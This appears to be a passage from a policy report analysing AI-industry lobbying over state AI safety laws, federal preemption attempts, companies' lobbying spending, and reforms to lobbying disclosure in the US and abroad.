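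Public concern about AI also grew between 2024 and 2026, and the laws passed more easily as it did. But the bills became milder over the same period, and OpenAI went from opposing them to supporting one. Because the largest affected companies supported the bill that passed 110–0, we can't infer from that vote whether legislators would have passed it over their objections. The vote on audits comes closer to testing this, because TechNet objected.

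The four fights are also connected. New York replaced its own text with California's, and Illinois started from both. If a lobbyist helped to remove something from SB 53 in September 2025, the effect could have reached New York and Illinois without further lobbying there. An influential contact in Sacramento would then matter far more than one in Albany or Springfield, and counting the three laws as separate results would miss this.

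Prominent fights are probably a poor guide to lobbying in general, because reporters covered these bills closely, which made quiet favours riskier. Even in these cases the public can't see everything. In California, people have to request the letters in which organisations support or oppose a bill, as California Insider's *California Lawmakers Reject Lobbying Transparency Bills to Explore Other Options* explains.

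Four cases are still enough to rule out the strongest claims. Three AI safety bills became law, so industry lobbyists can't stop every one. Illinois shelved OpenAI's liability shield and Newsom signed SB 53 despite OpenAI's letter, so companies don't get everything they ask for. But they do have some influence, since no state has kept the strictest parts of its first bill.

### The audit requirement in three states

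Audits are a better comparison than whole bills because supporters in all three states wanted much the same thing. MultiState notes that advocates pushed for independent audits in both earlier laws and failed. If audits were technically unsound, experts should have advised against them in every state, but California's own experts favoured independent evaluation.

Lobbyists' contacts don't easily explain the difference either. The same large companies operate in all three states and can afford well-connected lobbyists in each. TechNet argued against audits in Illinois, and nothing suggests that it had worse access in Springfield than the business associations had in Sacramento.

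The companies' positions changed more than their access did. By May 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both supported a bill that contained audits. Anthropic has long presented itself as the more safety-minded company, and a rule that binds its competitors burdens it relatively little. OpenAI had just spent weeks defending a bill that critics saw as a way to escape responsibility for mass deaths, so it had a reason to be seen supporting a stricter one. It may also have preferred matching state laws to a different law in every state. Once both companies had accepted the audits, TechNet was objecting on behalf of an industry whose most affected members disagreed with it.

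If this is right, companies influenced these laws mainly by deciding what they would publicly accept. A company needs someone to deliver that message, and a well-connected generalist can do so, but legislators were responding to the company. Before the audits begin, supporters can build up a profession of AI auditors, and the companies can ask the legislature for changes.

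## The federal fight over overriding state AI laws

While AI companies were adapting to state laws, several were also asking Congress to override them. Preemption is a hard test of lobbyists' influence because passing a law is harder than blocking one. But conditions in 2025 were about as favourable as the companies could have hoped. Republicans held the White House and both chambers of Congress, President Trump wanted state AI laws overridden, and preemption was a dominant subject for AI lobbyists all year, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026). By the end of November 2026, Congress still hadn't passed a preemption law.

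### Two failures in Congress in 2025

The first attempt was a provision in the Republicans' budget and tax bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, that would have barred states and cities from regulating AI for ten years. Such bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, so its backers didn't need any Democrats. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas led the effort. OpenAI and Google pushed for the provision, arguing that differing state laws would create legal uncertainty. Anthropic opposed it, arguing that the country couldn't wait for Congress to act, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*.

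Quinlan (2025) reports in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that state attorneys general, privacy groups and more than 260 state legislators objected to the ban. Some Senate Republicans did too, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from the wider bill. The margin overstates the opposition, because almost everyone who had supported the ban must have voted to remove it once it was going to fail. Republicans could lose only three of their 53 senators and still pass the bill, so a handful of objectors could force the ban out.

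The second attempt also failed. In November 2025, Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said Republican leaders were trying to add a similar ban to the yearly defence authorisation bill. Trump endorsed the idea on his social network and called for "one Federal Standard". Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, called it a "poison pill". Jonathan Walter, a policy adviser at a civil rights group, told Quinlan that the ban had nothing to do with defence and that companies were spending even more on lobbying for it than before.

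The industry could win on other subjects in the same defence bill. Lawmakers dropped provisions that would have limited chipmakers' ability to sell AI chips to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025). The chipmaker Nvidia had paid the firm Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck to lobby on semiconductor trade. Unlike supporters of preemption, Nvidia only needed to keep something out of the bill, and no state official stood to lose a law over chip exports. The administration also wanted the sales and approved them itself, so we can't tell how much Nvidia's lobbyists contributed.

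### Action without Congress

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that told the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

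An executive order needs only one person's signature, so a lobbyist's contacts should matter more here than in Congress. The day before the order, the lobbyist Bruce Mehlman joined Trump, the commerce secretary and technology executives at a televised White House meeting. The idea can't have started there, because the administration had proposed withholding broadband money in its AI plan that July, and reporters had seen a draft of the order in November that included the task force and the funding threat. Lobbyists may still have had a hand in the earlier versions.

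Federal officials tried again in 2026 to override state AI laws. In March, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, voted 2–0 to seek comment on a proposed statement about state AI laws. According to the proposal, federal rules would implicitly override a law such as Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to override state law. Bloomberg Government wrote of the order that a federal standard would need an act of Congress to outlast the administration.

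The pressure may still have changed one state's law. Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to the public and, according to EPIC, drops many of the earlier safety and testing requirements. Legislators had already amended the original act, so they might have weakened it again even without the lawsuits.

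### The drafts of 2026

Unlike the 2025 ban, the House draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June 2026 offered federal rules in exchange for overriding state laws. The 269-page draft would have required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call. Its revenue threshold of $500 million matched California's, and its definition of catastrophic risk was very similar. State attorneys general could have enforced the federal rules.

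In return, states would have lost their power to regulate the development, but not the use, of AI models for three years. A document from Trahan's office listed the laws at stake, including part of California's law on labelling AI content, its requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data, and the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The document described the safety laws as "federalized", a distinction the draft didn't make.

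Public First's Brad Carson, who also leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the override a "generational mistake". His group had started an advertising campaign in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, days before the draft came out. Another safety group, the Alliance for Secure AI, liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but opposed the override.

The override became weaker over the following months. Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from adding new duties for AI developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. It would not affect general laws, protections for children, states' own purchasing or rules for companies that use AI. Broadband Breakfast reports that on 19 November Trahan went further and called for "floor preemption", in which federal law sets a minimum and stricter state laws stay in force. The June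 draft would have set a ceiling that no state could go above.

Under a federal floor, someone would still have to decide which state laws are stricter than the federal one. New York's deadline for incident reports is plainly tighter than California's, but it isn't obvious whether a state law with tougher audits and lower fines than the federal law would count as stricter.

Trahan moved away from what most of the companies wanted, and none of the available explanations involves lobbyists hired for their connections. Safety groups were campaigning publicly against the override, and Trahan had faced objections to it before the draft came out. Sixteen days before the November announcement, voters had given Trahan's party control of Congress, which made concessions to Republicans less necessary. The effect of the advertisements can't be separated from that of the election based on the timing.

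The Senate talks involved Republican majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters account of their draft, which would have overridden state AI laws. It would also have required developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes, and let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, subject to appeal in court. One of Reuters's four sources was a lobbyist involved in the talks before the text was public, so at least one lobbyist had the kind of early access that clients pay for.

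That access didn't produce a law. Cruz cancelled a committee session on the bill before the August recess and said he wanted to concentrate on child safety. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that the senators were still divided in September over how far the bill should go. They also disagreed over who should run the safety tests. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed the lack of consensus partly to Trump's opposition to regulation. By 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar had both said that the committee wouldn't act before the election. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that any vote would have to wait for the lame duck, the period between the election and the start of the new Congress.

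A separate AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, failed around the same time because a Republican objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). The Senate passed two of Warner's other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency, so the Republican probably objected to the bill's subject rather than to Warner.

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects state laws to keep differing but thinks the election could lead to a federal standard. Trump can still veto any bill Congress passes.

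### What the companies spent

Outside lobbying firms received almost $130 million in 2025 for work related to AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. The total counts the full fee from every report that mentions AI or a related term, including "big data", "robotics" and "smart glasses". It therefore includes money spent on other issues, because a firm that lobbied for one client on taxes, tariffs and AI doesn't have to divide the fee. It also leaves out what companies reported spending on their own lobbying.

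The trend is also hard to measure. Bloomberg Government called the $37.2 million that firms earned in the last quarter of 2025 a record. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) reported more than $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36 percent on a year earlier. That implies about $39 million for early 2025, which is more than Bloomberg Government's record, so the two counts can't have used the same method. Fees are clearly rising, but we shouldn't read the difference between $37 million and $53 million as growth in a single quarter.

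The companies' own reports are more consistent. The table shows what four of them spent on federal lobbying, in millions of dollars.

| Company | Jan–Jun 2025 | Jul–Sep 2025 | Oct–Dec 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 | Apr–Jun 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 14.0 | 5.8 | 6.5 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Nvidia | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Anthropic | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| OpenAI | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

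Most of the 2025 figures come from three Axios reports, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending* (2025), *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) and *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026). For Meta and Nvidia, the first column shows the yearly total from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* minus the later quarters. Anthropic's figure for the end of 2025 comes from a similar subtraction, and the Washington Examiner reports a higher figure of $1.1 million. The 2026 figures come from Munis's *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* (2026), Tech Oversight's *$653 Million in Campaign Contributions, Armies of Lobbyists* (2026) and Issue One's *Big Tech Spends Millions to Buy Influence in Washington* (2026).

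Major AI companies' spending on lobbyists then rose sharply in the third quarter of 2026, as both parties criticised the industry and new regulation looked more likely, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter. This was the most of any large technology company but no more than usual for Meta.

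The companies spend most of this money on their own lobbying operations rather than on the contract lobbyists who usually feature in stories about access. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic paid outside firms $490,000, OpenAI paid them $330,000 and Microsoft paid them at least $772,000, roughly a third of each company's total.

The number of lobbyists has grown even faster than the fees. Moore (2026) reports in *AI Boom on K Street* that Public Citizen counted 3,570 lobbyists working on AI in 2025, or 26 percent of all federal lobbyists. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had the most, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63, Meta with 55 and the tax software company Intuit with 51. Of the 100 organisations with the most AI lobbyists, 91 were companies or their trade groups. Issue One counted 324 lobbyists working on any subject for six large technology companies in the second quarter of 2026.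 Only 30 were contract lobbyists who represented two or more of the six.

### Ties or expertise

The table lists some of the outside firms and people the AI companies chose, which gives some idea of whether they wanted access or expertise.

| Firm or lobbyist | AI clients | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Ballard Partners | Anthropic | Ties to Trump |
| Continental Strategy | Anthropic | Republican founders |
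| Avenue Solutions | Anthropic | Ties to Democratic members and their staff |
| BGR Group | Andreessen Horowitz, Nvidia, Databricks | Ties to the Trump administration and Congress |
| Tony Samp's practice at DLA Piper | OpenAI, Boston Dynamics | Samp was the first director of the Senate's AI caucus |
| Mehlman Consulting | Andreessen Horowitz, IBM, ElevenLabs | Long experience in technology policy |
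| Jeffries Strategies | Google, Amazon, Meta, Uber | Stewart Jeffries worked for Google and the House Judiciary Committee |

Anthropic's hiring looks most like buying access. It hired firms from both parties, and one of them, Avenue Solutions, advertises "well-established relationships" with Democrats in Congress, built over three decades. Anthropic added three outside firms at the end of 2025 and three more in early 2026. It already has plenty of people who can explain how models work, so it had less reason to pay outsiders for technical knowledge.

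OpenAI's hire is harder to classify because Samp offered both expertise and contacts. Samp was getting briefings on AI before most of Congress cared about it and had worked for Senator Martin Heinrich. DLA Piper also employs Richard Burr, a former Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee. Andreessen Horowitz hired Mehlman, a technology specialist, and BGR, a well-connected general firm. Andreessen Horowitz spent $1 million on outside lobbyists in 2025, more than three times as much as the year before, and the investor Marc Andreessen also advised Trump directly.

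Most of these firms already worked on technology. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the trade group Chamber of Progress, told Bloomberg Government that anyone who had lobbied on technology had "probably rebranded" as an AI lobbyist. Greta Joynes, who leads the telecommunications and technology practice at Brownstein, said she now talked about AI every day, but hadn't talked about it at all two years earlier. This resembles 1999 to 2008, when most of the lobbyists who moved into a busy subject were non-specialists. But people who already handled copyright, telecommunications or antitrust law had less to learn than someone who had worked only on farm bills.

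Some of the 3,570 lobbyists may still be working for the same clients as before. Keenan Austin Reed, who runs the Alpine Group, said that "there is no such thing as an AI client" because every client now uses AI. A lobbyist who has worked for a hospital chain for ten years may therefore enter the count when the chain starts asking about medical software. Many new clients also weren't seeking legislation. One startup, Coretsu, paid five firms $610,000 in one quarter while trying to sell AI tools to the government. A drone maker paid $30,000 for its first federal lobbyist.

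### One lobbyist's clients

A lobbyist's client list can obscure a lot, as Stewart Jeffries's case shows. He spent seven years as an antitrust lawyer for Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee, then handled government relations for Google, and now runs his own firm. Its disclosed clients in 2025 were Google, Amazon, Meta and Uber. Because all four mention AI in their reports or work in the field, Bloomberg Government classified all of the firm's revenue as AI-related.

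Jeffries looks like a generalist by industry, since his clients run a search engine, an online shop, social networks and a taxi service, but he may specialize in antitrust law, which matters to all four because they are large platforms. He also has contacts on a committee that deals with AI, intellectual property and competition. Counting him as a full-time AI lobbyist could be badly wrong, because the classification doesn't show how much of his work concerned preemption or the safety of advanced models.

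Other former House Judiciary Committee insiders have similar practices. Bob Goodlatte, a Republican who once chaired it, now represents Disney and a publishers' association on AI. Holland & Knight is closer to the idea of lobbyists who will work for anyone, since its clients include Waymo, which makes self-driving cars, and the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against harmful uses of technology.

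### Anthropic's dispute with the administration

Anthropic's case is the closest to a direct test of whether hiring connected people changes how the government treats a client. In October 2025, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, accused the company of pursuing "regulatory capture" by scaring people. Anthropic's lobbying spending fell slightly that quarter. Early in 2026, the company fell out with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models in classified work, and the administration moved to designate it a national security threat.

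Anthropic's lobbying spending then doubled. It hired Ballard Partners, and in the first quarter it lobbied on military procurement and its acceptable-use rules, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). In the second quarter its lobbyists met officials at the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury. But in June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, and its models went offline while the company tried to negotiate, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

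Anthropic's treatment got worse after it hired people with ties to Trump. That doesn't prove the ties were useless, because the company was hiring in response to trouble, and the controls might have come sooner or been harsher without Ballard. But connected lobbyists couldn't protect the company on the matter it cared about most.

Political connections can also hurt a company. Sacks complained that Anthropic had hired liberal staff to "lobby for the old Biden AI agenda". One of its in-house lobbyists had worked in President Biden's Justice Department, and another had been a senior Republican aide.

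OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump, and the company had no comparable quarrel with the Pentagon. Yet the government delayed the release of OpenAI's latest model as well. Nvidia won permission to sell its chips in China. Axios had noted in July 2025 that Nvidia was getting its way while spending less than other technology giants. Nvidia was asking for something the administration wanted anyway. Whether a company wanted the same thing as the administration seems to explain these three results better than lobbying budgets do.

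### What the companies want from federal rules

AI companies have different aims when they lobby Washington, though people who write about "the AI industry" often assume it has one. The companies disagreed openly about the 2025 ban, and their filings show other differences. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic concentrated on export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards, while OpenAI lobbied on copyright, cloud computing, infrastructure and privacy. Meta's subjects included children's online safety and energy.

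Bloomberg Government's $130 million includes fees from both AI companies and their opponents in several disputes. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants to protect musicians' copyrights from AI companies, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025. The songwriters' association ASCAP spent more on outside lobbyists than Anthropic did.

Sacks's accusation against Anthropic is a version of a much older argument, that large companies lobby for regulation because it hurts smaller competitors more. The columnist Timothy Carney goes further in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (2026), arguing that the industry has no need to capture regulations it created itself. There is some evidence for this, since Anthropic and OpenAI both backed the Illinois law, and the June draft in the House reused much of what California had already required of them. Companies that have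 already paid to comply with such rules would naturally want their competitors to do the same.

But the heaviest duties in California's law and the House draft begin at $500 million in annual revenue, so they spare most startups. Such rules can't do much to protect the leading companies from small rivals, although they could still burden a company with $600 million in revenue more than one with many billions. The Senate draft fits the argument even less well, because Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies whose models the government could have blocked. OpenAI and Google had also spent 2025 trying to remove state rules altogether, which suggests they did not think those rules kept competitors out.

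Sacks had an interest too, since he is a venture capitalist and venture capitalists invest in the startups he was defending. Anthropic's lobbying could reflect a sincere fear of dangerous AI, a desire for commercial advantage, or both, and we can't tell from its public positions so far which matters more. Support for a rule that hurt Anthropic more than its rivals would be better evidence of sincerity.

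### State officials, parties and voters

State officials probably had better connections in this fight than the lobbyists the companies hired. State attorneys general and legislators often know their own senators well, having campaigned with them and shared donors and voters, and a senator who ignores them will face complaints at home. The more than 260 state legislators who objected to the ban in 2025 were using the kind of tie that lobbying firms sell, and they were defending their own power to make laws.

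Preemption failed even though Republicans controlled Congress and the White House and Trump supported it, publicly so in the second attempt. The party was split between those who wanted a single market for AI and those who didn't want Washington to cancel state laws. Alex Vogel, whose lobbying firm represents Nvidia, told Oprysko that AI is "really not a binary partisan issue". A firm with close ties to one party's leaders is less useful when those leaders can't get their own members to vote with them.

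Voters probably mattered as well, though the polling is weak evidence of this. Moore cites a Gallup survey in which 97 percent of Americans supported regulating AI. But almost nobody opposes every rule, and a person who wants AI regulated could be happy with a single federal law in place of 50 state ones. The survey suggests that banning state AI laws without passing federal rules would be politically dangerous, but it is little help in judging support for the Trahan and Obernolte bill.

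Nearly every AI proposal in Congress failed over these two years, including the Senate draft and Warner's bill, which would have added safety rules, so companies that preferred no federal regulation got what they wanted. Their lobbyists may have helped, but Trump's opposition and disagreements among senators were enough to stall those bills.

The companies' best remaining opportunity may be a late deal on a must-pass package. In June 2026, Mehlman predicted that AI would be one of the two subjects on which the parties were most likely to pass laws together in 2027 and 2028, though he has an interest in clients believing this. If he is right, most of what the companies have sought since 2025 will depend on whether the legislation lets stricter state laws stand.

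## What disclosure rules reveal, and which changes would help

Federal lobbying reports don't name the officials a lobbyist met or the side a client took, so researchers have had to infer much of this from lobbyists' past jobs and campaign donations. The reports also cover only people who meet the LDA's definition of a lobbyist, and a well-connected former official can do a lot of paid work without meeting it.

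### Who has to register in Washington

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), a person counts as a lobbyist for a particular client if they are paid, make more than one lobbying contact for that client, and spend at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying over any three-month period. A contact is a call, message or conversation that tries to influence a member of Congress, a congressional aide, the president or certain other executive officials. Asking for a meeting doesn't count. The 20 percent includes contacts and the research and planning for them. Even if someone meets this test, a lobbying firm doesn't have to register for a client that pays it $3,500 or less for lobbying in a quarter, and an organisation with its own lobbyists is exempt if it spends $16,000 or less on lobbying in a quarter.

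Suppose a former Senate committee aide joins a law firm that advises an AI company. Over three months she works 100 hours for the company, spending 15 preparing for and making calls to old colleagues about a preemption bill and 85 explaining state laws to the company. She has made several contacts, but she isn't legally a lobbyist because lobbying took up only 15 percent of her time for the company. One of her partners spends 25 of his 100 hours planning the campaign and drafting an amendment for her to send. He spends enough time lobbying to qualify, but he isn't a lobbyist either because he never contacts an official. The firm doesn't have to register for this client, even if the company pays it $100,000 for the lobbying. The House guidance has almost the same example, with two lawyers at 15 and 25 percent.

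If the company had needed only 45 hours of legal advice, the same 15 hours of lobbying would have been 25 percent of the aide's time, and she would have had to register. Whether the same lobbying is disclosed can therefore depend on how much other work the client buys, and large law firms offer many other services.

If the company had registered lobbyists of its own, it would still have to include payments to outside firms in its reported total, whether or not those firms register, but the public would see only a larger number. An executive's lobbying can also appear only as part of the total. In another of the guidance's examples, a defence contractor's chief executive flies to Washington to discuss a contract. The company counts the cost of the trip but doesn't list the chief executive as a lobbyist, because lobbying takes up less than 20 percent of the job. The same rule applies to the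 heads of AI companies.

Registered lobbyists report the issues and bill numbers they lobbied on, the chambers and agencies they contacted, and their fees to the nearest $10,000. They don't have to disclose any text they supplied to lawmakers or agencies. Reports are due 20 days after the quarter ends, so a meeting on 1 July may not be reported until 20 October, and then only as a record that the firm contacted the Senate.

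Coalitions have to name a member only if it gives more than $5,000 towards lobbying in a quarter and helps direct the work. They can list members on a public website instead. In one of the House's examples, 100 members of an association each pay $30,000 a month towards its lobbying, and one of them sends in a list of its priorities and answers the lobbyists' occasional questions. The association doesn't have to name that member, because the member isn't directing the lobbying.

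### Former officials who don't register

*Shadow Lobbyists* (d'Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2023) investigates how much lobbying work goes unregistered by examining how a firm's revenue changes when a former member of Congress or congressional aide joins it without registering. The economists call these recruits "potential" shadow lobbyists because they may not be legally required to register.

One study used career records to follow 129 firms with ten or more registered lobbyists from 1998 to 2012, and identified 35 former aides and 8 former members who joined them. A firm's lobbying revenue rose by 10 to 20 percent when one of these people joined. The rise was sudden, with no sign of growth beforehand, and came mostly from new clients. The average firm had 42 clients at a time and gained about six.

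Firms that hired former officials did not also hire more registered lobbyists, as they would be expected to if they were hiring because business was already booming. The economists also tested whether extra staff of any kind could raise revenue by freeing up the lobbyists' time. They drew random samples from 4,969 unregistered employees who had never worked in Congress. In samples that varied about as much as the shadow lobbyists did, these employees had no clear effect on revenue.

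A shadow lobbyist had about the same effect as a typical registered lobbyist, who can lobby full time. If the recruits kept to the 20 percent rule, they achieved as much in a fifth of the time. D'Este and colleagues think that either the recruits were exceptionally good or many firms weren't following the rule.

There are also legal explanations that don't require exceptional talent. Former officials could win clients and leave the lobbying to colleagues, since persuading a company to sign a contract isn't lobbying. The economists rule out that a famous recruit mainly lets a firm charge its existing clients more, but the recruit could also attract new ones. And someone who never contacts an official, like the partner in the example, can plan campaigns full time without registering, even if the time threshold were lowered.

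Tom Daschle, a former Democratic leader of the Senate, is the best-known case. He joined the law firm Alston & Bird as a "policy advisor", and its lobbying revenue rose from $2.6 million in 2004 to $6.6 million in 2005. He didn't register as a lobbyist until 2016.

Across the large firms, d'Este and colleagues attribute about $149 million to shadow lobbyists, or 1.8 percent of revenue. They found no effect at smaller firms, though many of those have gaps in their records. The total leaves out companies' own staff, think tanks and strategy consultancies, so the true figure is probably higher. But the reports already cover nearly all the money paid to lobbying firms, and the larger gap is what registered lobbyists don't have to disclose.

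### What auditors check

Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), checks a sample of lobbying reports every year. Its *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026) covers 101 quarterly reports. Lobbyists could document their income or expenses for an estimated 94 percent of reports, but they had records to support every lobbyist named for only 80 percent.

About 22 percent of reports may have left out government jobs that a lobbyist had to disclose, with a margin of error of 9 points. Research on the revolving door that relies on these disclosures will therefore count some former aides as lobbyists without connections. GAO and the better academic studies compare the disclosures with other sources.

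The law doesn't require GAO to look for people who never registered, and enforcement rarely reaches them either. D'Este and colleagues found only one referral for unregistered lobbying in the law's history, in 2014. Most referrals concern lobbyists who missed a report. The House and Senate send these to the U.S. Attorney's Office in Washington, which received 12,391 of them for 2016 to 2025 and has one full-time coordinator and three part-time paralegals to handle them. By December 2025, the lobbyists had filed the missing reports in 46 percent of cases. Many of the remaining cases concern people who have left the firm, so the backlog looks worse than it is.

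### Rules that show more

Several other governments already collect what the LDA leaves out. The table compares them.

| System | What the public can see | What stays hidden | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDA | Client, lobbyists, issues, fees, chambers and agencies | Officials met, side taken | 20 days after the quarter |
| Eight US states | Side taken on each bill | What lobbyists asked for in private | Usually monthly or twice a year |
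| Canada | Officials met, date and subject | Unplanned conversations, emails | By the 15th of the next month |
| Ireland | Officials contacted, subject and result sought | Details of each conversation | Three times a year |
| European Union | Meetings that commissioners hold with lobbyists, and each registered group's yearly budget | Most lobbying of national governments, which also vote on EU laws | Commissioners publish meetings within about two weeks |

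Colorado, Iowa, Massachusetts, Montana, Nebraska, New Jersey, Rhode Island and Wisconsin have position disclosure. *CHORUS* (Hall, Basseches and colleagues, 2024) combines their records with positions from committee hearings in other states, for a total of almost 13 million positions from 17 states. The 17 include Illinois, because its committees record the positions of people who testify or sign up for or against a bill. They do not include California or New York.

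The main weakness of position disclosure is that lobbyists can declare themselves neutral. Neutral positions made up 67 percent of the total in Iowa and 57.5 percent in Colorado, but only 26 percent in Nebraska and Wisconsin. Some neutral lobbyists are negotiating over wording, while others may be hiding what they want, and Hall and colleagues can't tell which are which. Their data also count "support with amendments" as plain support, although the amendments may matter more to the client than the bill.

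Canada comes closest to recording lobbyists' access to officials. Lobbyists must report each conversation they arrange in advance with a senior official, and name the official. The Office of the Commissioner of Lobbying of Canada's *Annual report 2025-26* (2026) counted 39,879 of these reports in a year, including 13,752 that named members of parliament and 3,009 that named officials in the prime minister's office.

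The office also asks officials to check a sample of the reports that name them. In 2025–26 they confirmed 1,545 of 1,833 reports and corrected errors in another 191, about one in ten. In 53 cases the official said they hadn't attended, and in 33 a report left out an official who had. Lobbyists might list absent officials to impress clients, or because they copied the names from a meeting invitation. Checks like these cost little and would work in Washington.

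Critics of disclosure say that nobody reads the data, and few citizens do, judging by the Canadian office's 6,987 callers and correspondents, of whom 354 were members of the public and 21 were academics or others. Most readers get the information from someone who has processed it first. Hall and colleagues' records feed a free website, howdotheylobby.org, that shows which groups agree and disagree in each state, according to the Institute at Brown for Environment and Society (2024). To make the records usable, Hall and colleagues had to write separate software for most of the states' websites and merge different spellings of the same name. In Massachusetts, merging reduced 4,371 apparent organisations to about 2,670. Giving each organisation one official identification number would make much of that work unnecessary.

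### What happened when the rules changed

In 2007, Congress tightened the waiting periods that former members and senior aides must observe before they can lobby their old colleagues. Very few people in the study of shadow lobbyists worked at large firms before 2005, but their number grew strongly from 2007. By the end of 2012, firms that employed any of them had about one of them for every nine registered lobbyists who had worked in Congress. The data company that supplied most of the career records was founded in 2006, so better records could explain the growth. D'Este and colleagues therefore searched for about 300 former aides who left between 2004 and 2007 and were missing from the company's records. They found very few at lobbying firms, so the rise is probably real.

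The stricter waiting periods are a plausible cause, but in 2009 the Obama administration also barred many recent lobbyists from government jobs, which gave people who wanted those jobs another reason not to register. D'Este and colleagues also cite research by Palmer and Schneer, who found that waiting periods steered former members of Congress away from lobbying and onto company boards. Rules that put registered lobbyists at a disadvantage can lead people to stop registering without stopping their work.

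Canada lowered its threshold for registering lobbyists without adding a penalty for those who register. Until January 2026, a company or nonprofit with its own lobbyists had to register only if they spent about 32 hours on lobbying in four weeks. The commissioner of lobbying, Nancy Bélanger, cut this to eight hours, and her office now counts the hours of all employees together. According to the office, the old standard came from American law and had let a considerable amount of lobbying go unregistered. Contract lobbyists already had to register for every client, so the change didn't affect them.

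Within four months, 211 new organisations and companies had joined the register, equal to about 5 percent of those named in it during the year. Penrose (2026) reported in *Corporate employee lobbying up more than 70% after changes to registration requirements* that company registrations in January were more than double their five-year monthly average. Some of these companies may have been new to lobbying, but the timing suggests that many had already been lobbying without appearing in the register.

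The newcomers don't seem to have reported many meetings, however. In February and March 2026, lobbyists reported 32 percent more conversations with officials than in the same months of 2024. From October to December 2025, before the change, they had reported 34 percent more than two years earlier. (The early months of 2025 are a poor comparison because Parliament was suspended.) The lower threshold mostly added names to the register rather than uncovering many hidden meetings.

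British Columbia required far more lobbyists to report in 2020, and its registrar spoke of a 100 percent rise in registrations, according to a member of parliament's question to a Canadian House of Commons committee. Six years later, some organisations were still not used to the rules. For six months in 2026, the province suspended fines for certain breaches by unregistered lobbyists, and it now lets some of them read educational material instead of facing an investigation, according to the Office of the Registrar of Lobbyists' *Registrar announces Enforcement through Education, following conclusion of temporary fine freeze* (2026).

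### Ranking the possible rules

The table ranks seven possible rules by how much new information the public could expect from each, allowing for how easily lobbyists could avoid the rule. The last column gives an example from the AI cases.

| Rank | Rule | What it would have shown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A log of officials met | Who saw Governor Hochul's staff before the RAISE Act rewrite |
| 2 | Position and requested change on each bill | Which AI lobbyists wanted preemption and which opposed it |
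| 3 | A lower threshold for registering | Former officials whom AI companies pay for advice |
| 4 | Publication of draft text | Who proposed dropping audits from SB 53 |
| 5 | Filing before the vote | Who was lobbying on the ten-year ban before the Senate rejected it |
| 6 | Past government jobs and current clients in one record | How many AI lobbyists are generalists or former aides |
| 7 | Funders of coalitions | Which companies paid for TechNet's lobbying against audits in Illinois |

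**A log of officials met** would provide information that nothing else can replace, and Canada already collects it on a large scale. A researcher could match meetings with later changes to a bill, and check whether legislators granted requests from lobbyists with old ties more often than similar requests from others. The log wouldn't prove that a meeting caused a change. But if it showed that the governor's staff had met no opponents of the RAISE Act in the months before the rewrite, the case that lobbying caused the rewrite would be much weaker.

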